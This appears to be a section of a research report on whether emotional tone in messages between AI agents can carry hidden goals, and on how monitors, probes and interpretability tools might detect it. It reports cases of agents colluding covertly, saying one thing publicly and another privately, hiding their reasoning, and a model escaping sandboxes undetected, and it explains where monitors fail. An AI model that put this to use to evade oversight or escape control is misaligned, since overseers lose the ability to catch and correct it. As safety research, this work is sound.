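Agents that work together often run on copies of the same model, so they would often meet the shared-base condition. But reading a message does not normally change their weights. Demonstrations of subliminal learning also usually need tens of thousands of training examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), while a scheduling agent may read only a few messages from a purchasing agent. Cloud and colleagues tried to identify the teacher's trait by giving a model examples of the teacher's output to read, but Hadley and Gultepe report that this failed.

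The training method can also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. But Morgulis and Hewitt found the effect when they trained all the weights on a steered teacher's output, and Tang and colleagues also found it with full training. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* cites evidence that the training and test prompts need to share some context for a trait to appear, so the trait might not appear in a new setting.

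An agent can sometimes pick up a bias from reading text, without any training. *Thought Virus* (2026) found a bias that weakened as it spread through a network of six agents but stayed above baseline.

Subliminal learning could affect a team more directly if the team's developer later trained a new model on the agents' messages. The new model might then acquire a trait that no agent picked up from reading the messages, especially if it had the same base model as the agents that wrote them. This route would be slower than the one in the hypothesis, and it would not need an emotional tone.

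### Why the evidence does not extend to tone

These studies show that a model can acquire a trait from text whose meaning gives no sign of it. This makes the monitoring part of the hypothesis more plausible, because a check of everything the messages state could still miss something that influences a model trained on them. The evidence that emotion carries the trait is much weaker. Numbers and choices can transmit preferences without any tone, and the faithful paraphrases could have transmitted them through details of wording unrelated to mood.

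The quirks in a teacher model's numbers may affect only close copies of that teacher. Tone may pass more easily between different models, because they learn from ordinary text what an anxious sentence sounds like. That shared knowledge would also make tone easier for a monitor to detect.

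## Detecting a goal carried by tone

A language model can usually recognise an anxious message, but recognising a goal behind the anxiety is harder. A monitor would have to notice the tone, work out which outcome it favours, and distinguish the message from the many whose senders are worried for innocent reasons. No known published test measures how well any monitor does this. The closest existing tests are of secret collusion, where some agents in a group work towards an outcome that their operator has not approved.

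These tests usually report a monitor's recall (the share of guilty cases it catches) at a fixed false-alarm rate (the share of innocent cases it flags). They also report AUROC, the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen guilty case higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Reading the messages

The simplest monitor is a filter that looks for listed words. It might find "worried" in the purchasing agent's message, but it can't tell what the worry is about. A sentiment classifier scores the mood of the whole message, though it can be inaccurate on agents' writing, as Ben chaabane and colleagues found on Moltbook. Even a perfect classifier would only label the message unhappy, and many messages about late deliveries would get the same label.

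A language model acting as a judge can read a whole message log and answer a question about it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* compared judges with simpler text monitors on committees of three to eight agents, all copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-14B. The agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options. In 1,000 of the discussions, some agents had private instructions to covertly push the option that the evidence didn't support. Each monitor had to decide before the vote and was allowed to flag 1% of 1,900 innocent discussions.

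| Monitor | Attempts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on word counts | 20% | 0.68 |
| ModernBERT, a small language model trained for the task | 18% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B as a judge | 10% | 0.67 |
| Mistral-Small-24B as a judge | 25% | 0.67 |

The judges' AUROC was 0.97 when they read the log after the vote, because the colluders had by then voted for the option they were pushing. Anyone testing a monitor for tone could make the same mistake of showing it the outcome. An anxious message looks much more suspicious once the reader knows that the scheduling agent later canceled an order.

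The text monitors did badly before the vote mainly because there was little to find. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder had yet argued for the target option in public. A monitor given every agent's position in every round caught only 5% of attempts. The word-count classifier caught four times as many, so the colluders' wording may have revealed something that their stated positions did not. That would be encouraging for detecting a goal from tone, but the advantage appeared only at the strict threshold, and the two monitors had the same AUROC.

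### Asking an agent off the record

A monitor can also ask an agent for its opinion privately and compare the answer with what the agent tells other agents. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents discuss whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. Each time an agent spoke, it gave a public message and a private answer that, according to its prompt, the other agent would never see. The study covered ten models and 750 discussions of five rounds each.

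In some discussions, the prompt gave one agent a reason to keep the other happy, such as a debt to a sponsor or an upcoming joint grant application, but did not tell it to agree. The agent's public and private decisions differed 39.9% of the time, compared with 2.8% when the prompt contained no such background. The figure was 0.5% when the background supported the agent's own position, so extra text alone did not cause the difference. Rates varied widely between models, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 9.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at more than 90%.

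The agents' prose showed the difference less clearly than their decisions did. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues removed the stated decisions and had a classifier compare the remaining texts in pairs. It found a contradiction in 19.4% of the pairs and judged 65.3% neutral, meaning that neither text confirmed or contradicted the other. A monitor that compared only the prose would have reported a conflict about half as often as the decisions differed.

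The pressure in this experiment came from facts in the prompt, so the results are not direct evidence about tone. The method detects an agent that adjusts its answer to its audience, but it would probably miss a scheduling agent that had turned against Supplier B after reading anxious messages. That agent would have read the same messages before answering in private, so it would probably give the same answer both times. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the private answers as a second kind of output, which may be no closer than the first to what the model "believes".

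Asking an agent to explain itself has similar problems. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents' statements about who was responsible for a decision had little to do with how far they had compromised. The paper recommends auditing behaviour trial by trial instead of relying on such reports.

### Irony, metaphor and allusion

A non-literal message means something other than what its words state. Different kinds take different context to understand. "We're skating on thin ice with Supplier B" uses a common metaphor, which will have appeared many times in a language model's training data. Recognizing irony requires knowing the facts of the situation. Understanding an allusion such as "let's not have another October" requires knowing what happened in October, which perhaps only the two agents know.

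Suppose the purchasing agent writes "Another flawless delivery from Supplier B" about a supplier that is late one time in five. The agent writes this sincerely after 10% of punctual deliveries and ironically after 40% of late ones. Sincere and ironic uses then each follow 8% of all deliveries (0.8 × 0.1 and 0.2 × 0.4), so a monitor that sees only the sentence has a 50% chance of guessing correctly which it is. A better language model would not help much, because the sentence is the same in both cases. Looking up the delivery date would show whether the sentence was sincere.

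Sentiment classifiers are especially likely to misread an ironic compliment because its words are positive. Larger models can make a related mistake when they lack context, as GPT-5 did when it mistook a woman's scornful laughter for amusement.

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, measured how much worse a judge detects collusion when it lacks the agents' shared context. In one test, the agents used a convention that outsiders did not know. Even strong Claude models could not tell colluding games from honest ones by reading the transcripts unless they had first seen a few examples of the convention. When Claude Sonnet instead saw examples of a different kind of collusion, it caught 11 of 20 colluding games. With so few games, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. *Who Else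 Is In?* (2026) likewise found that agents can recognise shared intent in language too vague for a monitor to act on confidently.

An arbitrary convention is an extreme case. A judge who has the delivery records and the agents' earlier messages would often understand a worried message about a supplier as well as the receiver does.

One way to give a monitor the full context is to use the receiving model as the monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic uses to find harmful requests from users. After each reply, the software adds a short instruction for Claude to assess whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra computation, because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the system flagged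 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

One could use the same approach to ask a scheduling agent what its colleague seemed to want and whether the message gave any reason for it. The published figures would not carry over. They measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harms that both systems miss. They also come from a system that looks for people misusing the model, whereas the task here is to detect whether another agent has influenced the model doing the assessing. If a worried tone had already changed the scheduling agent's judgement of Supplier B, that change might also affect the agent's assessment of the message.

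### Comparing decisions with and without the tone

A monitor can measure a message's effect on its recipient without interpreting the message. For example, an experimenter can have another model rewrite a purchasing agent's anxious note to a scheduling agent in a neutral tone, keeping every date, quantity and request. Some copies of the scheduling agent then receive the original and others receive the rewrite, with the rest of their context identical. If the copies make different decisions, the cause is something the rewrite removed.

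Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the experimenter has to repeat each version many times. For two versions that lead to some decision with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, so the test would wrongly report a difference in 5% of experiments where none existed. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

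Suppose the scheduling agent looks for another supplier 60% of the time after the original and 50% of the time after the rewrite. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or 384 runs. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 runs of each version should be enough. The number of runs needed rises quickly as the effect gets smaller or the decision rarer.

| Decision rate, original and rewrite | Runs needed for each version |
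|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 90 |
| 60% and 50% | 390 |
| 55% and 50% | 1,560 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |

The last row matters most for safety. A message that raised the chance of a harmful action from 1% to 2% would be hard to detect this way, even though the action might be far more serious than a change of supplier.

Running one message 390 times shows only the effect of that message, which might depend on an odd phrase that other anxious messages lack. Using 40 messages, with ten runs of each version, would take about the same number of runs and provide more evidence about tone in general. However, runs of the same message tend to resemble one another, so the experimenter might need more runs.

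Rewriting an anxious message in a neutral tone also changes its wording and probably makes it shorter. In earlier experiments, paraphrasing a question affected accuracy more than adding an emotional sentence did. A third version, which paraphrases the message but keeps the anxiety, would control for this. If the agent responds the same way to both anxious versions but differently to the neutral one, the change of wording alone can't explain the result. A separate model should also list the facts and requests in each version to check that none are missing.

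A difference in decisions would show that the tone had an effect, but that effect may be proper, since alarm in a colleague's voice is a reason to check the stock. To show that the agent had acquired a goal, the experimenter would have to repeat the comparison with other tasks, such as planning storage or drawing up next year's budget.

Testing both versions takes about 780 runs, so a developer could not do it for every message that agents exchange. It suits an audit before deployment, or a sample of messages afterwards. If the developer can see the model's output probabilities, the decision is a single word, and the agent does not reason first, the developer can read the probability of each choice directly and needs only one run of each version.

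*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) describes a related monitor for collusion among agents in a simulated auction, where agents could influence one another through internal states as well as text. The monitor looks for unusual internal activity and estimates how much a communication changes the probabilities of the receiver's possible actions. Its AUROC was 0.993 when all the agents used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones, which suggests that detection may be less reliable in teams that mix models. Collusion also probably changed the agents' bids far more than a worried tone would, so a goal carried by tone may be harder to detect.

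Another way to measure effects is to look at how well the whole team does. *Colosseum* (2026) uses both a language model that judges the agents' conversations and a measure based on regret, the gap between what the team achieved and what it could have achieved. If the scheduling agent kept paying more for parts because it distrusted Supplier B, regret would rise even if every message looked normal. But regret would also rise if the agent were just bad at its job, and a goal that didn't hurt the team's performance wouldn't raise it.

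### Neutral rewriting as a safeguard

A developer could also deliver only the neutral rewrite of each message. This would weaken any influence that depended on tone, even if nobody had recognised it. Unlike the warning that protected agents in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, this defence would not depend on the message openly asking agents to pass something on.

The rewriting model would have to be reliable, because it would process every message. Like a summariser, it might drop a restriction, for example by mistaking "please don't order before Friday" for nervousness. It might also add a slant, as the paraphrasing model did in the experiment by Gisler and colleagues, so developers should check the rewriter before they train new models on its output.

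The main cost is that tone often carries useful information. Suppose 2% of delivery dates are likely to slip again. The purchasing agent sounds doubtful about 60% of these and about 5% of the dates that will hold. When the scheduling agent reads a doubtful message, the chance of another delay rises to

(0.6 × 0.02) / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.20

Removing the doubt leaves it at 2%. The scheduling agent would then treat a date with a one-in-five chance of slipping the same as any other date, and the factory might run out of parts.

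A better rewriter would put the useful part of the tone into words:

> Supplier B has moved its delivery from 3 March to 10 March. We have parts in stock until 12 March. Please update the production schedule. The sender is concerned about the new date but gives no reason.

The scheduling agent can now ask for the reason, and a monitor can see that the message expresses concern. This version no longer hides anything in its tone, but the concern can still affect the receiver. The developer could limit that influence by allowing only three levels of urgency. A label with three possible values carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, per message. Over 20 messages, that is up to about 32 bits, so labels reduce what a sender can convey but don't eliminate it. They also make it easy to count how often each agent marks messages about each supplier as urgent.

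Developers should also keep the original messages. An agent's distress can be an early sign that its task has gone wrong, and a supervisor who receives only neutral messages would miss it.

### What the receiver writes while it reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read that text too. If the scheduling agent wrote "the purchasing agent sounds desperate to get away from Supplier B, so I'll look for alternatives", the monitor could easily see that the message's tone had influenced it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and final outputs alone.

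This advantage is shrinking. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected in May.

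凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model tested managed problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when researchers asked them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being asked.

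If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a goal implied by tone, that is weak evidence that the tone had no effect. A person can infer in a second or two that a worried colleague wants the parts to arrive, and a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything doesn't need to write that inference down. It may still do so out of habit, so its reasoning is worth reading. If the tone biases a choice without any inference, there may be no relevant step to write.

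A monitor that sees only actions can also miss misbehavior. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, in simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can do. In the weakest sandbox, the model escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. An agent that chooses a different supplier because of a colleague's mood takes no complicated or forbidden action, so such a monitor has very little to detect.

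### Probes for emotion and for decisions

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Emotion vectors can serve as probes without further training. While the scheduling agent read a message and prepared to act, the software would measure how strongly the agent's activity aligned with the "desperate" or "anxious" vector and raise an alarm if the measurement passed a threshold. Such a probe could detect emotion that doesn't show in the text, such as the desperation behind Claude's cheating in Anthropic's steering experiment, where its written reasoning stayed calm.

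The existing experiments show what these vectors respond to, but they don't measure how often an alarm based on them would be right. The "desperate" vector becomes active when a model reads about a desperate character, so a scheduling agent that reads an anxious message might set off the alarm even if the message didn't change its decision.

Research on collusion has run into this problem. Rose and colleagues trained probes on agents in committee discussions, some of which had instructions to collude, and combined the scores of all the agents in a group. On each of four open-weight models, the best way of combining them reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 in the card games where judges reading the transcript had failed. The probes transferred only partly to situations where agents colluded without instructions. In one of these, the agents mentioned their coordination in two of 229 episodes,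 so reading the transcript would rarely have revealed the collusion either.

The near-perfect scores mainly reflected whether an agent had read instructions to collude, rather than whether it was colluding. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* added agents that received the same instructions but refused. A probe trained by the method of Rose and colleagues could not distinguish these agents from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). The researchers also rebuilt a different published detector, which flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

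With refusers included in the training data, the new probe caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate and separated colluders from refusers perfectly, but most of this apparent success still came from information in the prompt. The refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence saying that they had declined. When the researchers removed the instructions and private messages from the context and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

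The researchers then gave agents identical prompts, let each one choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on the choices. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.73 with the instructions removed, so the agents' activity contained some information about their decisions. It was much weaker as a practical monitor, catching 45% of attempts.

The same controls would work for emotion. Researchers could give many copies of a scheduling agent the same anxious message, then separate the copies that changed their plans from those that did not. A probe that scored both groups equally would only be detecting that an agent had read something anxious, which a sentiment classifier could do with less computation. Researchers should also check whether simple features of the messages could explain a probe's results. In the committee experiment, a classifier that used only message length, message count, speaking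 order and group size distinguished colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.883. Anxious messages are often longer than calm ones, so a supposed emotion detector might be measuring length.

One result is more promising for detecting a goal that no instruction mentions. The researchers trained some agents to favour a particular outcome, so the goal was in their weights and not in any prompt. Probes developed on the instructed agents identified these trained agents with an AUROC of 0.995, using messages written before any of the agents had argued for that outcome in public. A goal acquired through tone would also come without an instruction, but it would come from the context rather than from training. The probes may have detected traces of the training as well as the goal.

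### Turning internal activity into text

A probe tests for something that researchers have chosen in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended tool built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns the model's internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so a description that leaves out something important should score worse.

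The researchers used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed cases in which the model thought it was being tested but did not say so, and other methods supported these findings. The tool can also reveal facts the model has inferred about a user, such as their occupation. Applied to the scheduling agent, it might produce a description such as "the sender wants to drop this supplier", even if neither agent had written this. A monitor could then check the description for a goal, as it would check a message.

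The training does not directly reward descriptions for being accurate or easy to understand, though they did become more informative as training went on. A plausible sentence about a colleague's wishes could still be wrong, so the researchers confirmed their main findings by other means.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies the concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report an improved version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. If a scheduling agent works out its colleague's goal from an emotional reaction, that goal is one such step.

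Both tools seem best suited to cases where the receiver infers a goal, because the inference should leave a concept for them to find. If anxiety simply made the scheduling agent more cautious, its activity might contain no representation of the sender's wishes, and an emotion probe would be more likely to detect the change.

Anthropic has recently put more effort into such methods. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary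 line of defence. They also require access to the model's internal activity, so a company that rents its agents from another developer, and usually sees only their text, would have to rely on that developer to run the monitor.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 carries a hidden goal in its tone. A detector catches 95% of these messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Of a million messages, 100 carry a goal, and the detector finds 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the remaining 999,900, which is 9,999 messages. The share of its alarms that are right is

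95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

A person who spent two minutes on each alarm would need about 336 hours to find 95 real cases, assuming they could recognise one.

The table shows the same calculation with performance figures from the committee experiment. Applying those figures to tone in single messages probably overstates detection performance, because the monitors in that experiment judged whole discussions and the best probe relied mostly on the instructions.

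| Detector | Real cases caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical detector (95% recall, 1% false alarms) | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Best text judge (25%, 1%) | 25 | 9,999 | 0.2% |
| Best probe (86%, 1%) | 86 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Best probe, stricter threshold (70%, 0.1%) | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than catching a few more real cases. For half of its alarms to be correct, the hypothetical detector could flag only about one in 10,500 innocent messages.

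Several messages together can provide stronger evidence of a hidden goal than one message alone. Suppose one agent in 10,000 has a hidden goal that affects the tone of everything it writes, and a detector flags 95% of messages from such agents and 1% of messages from other agents. Each alarm then multiplies the odds that an agent has a hidden goal by 95. The chance is still about 1% after one alarm, but it rises to 47% if the agent's next message also sets off the detector, and to 99% after a third. This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, which would not be true for tone. An agent that a developer has told to write with feeling would set off the detector repeatedly for the same innocent reason. Comparing each agent with its own usual style would remove some of these errors, but it would also hide a goal that had been present from the start.

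The false-alarm rate can change after the developer sets the threshold. In the committee experiment, thresholds set on one wording of the prompts stopped giving the intended rate when the wording changed, and the researchers had to reset them using data that included a similar change. A monitor for tone would often face such changes. If several suppliers ran late in the same week, most of the team's messages might sound worried, and a threshold set during a quiet month would produce many false alarms.

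Developers can make a larger share of alarms correct by checking only messages that come just before an important decision, such as a large purchase. If one in 100 of those messages carries a hidden goal, 49% of the same detector's alarms would be right. Developers can also make false alarms less disruptive. Instead of stopping the team's work, an alarm could make the software send the receiver a neutral version of the message, with any urgency or doubt stated in words, and save the original for later study.
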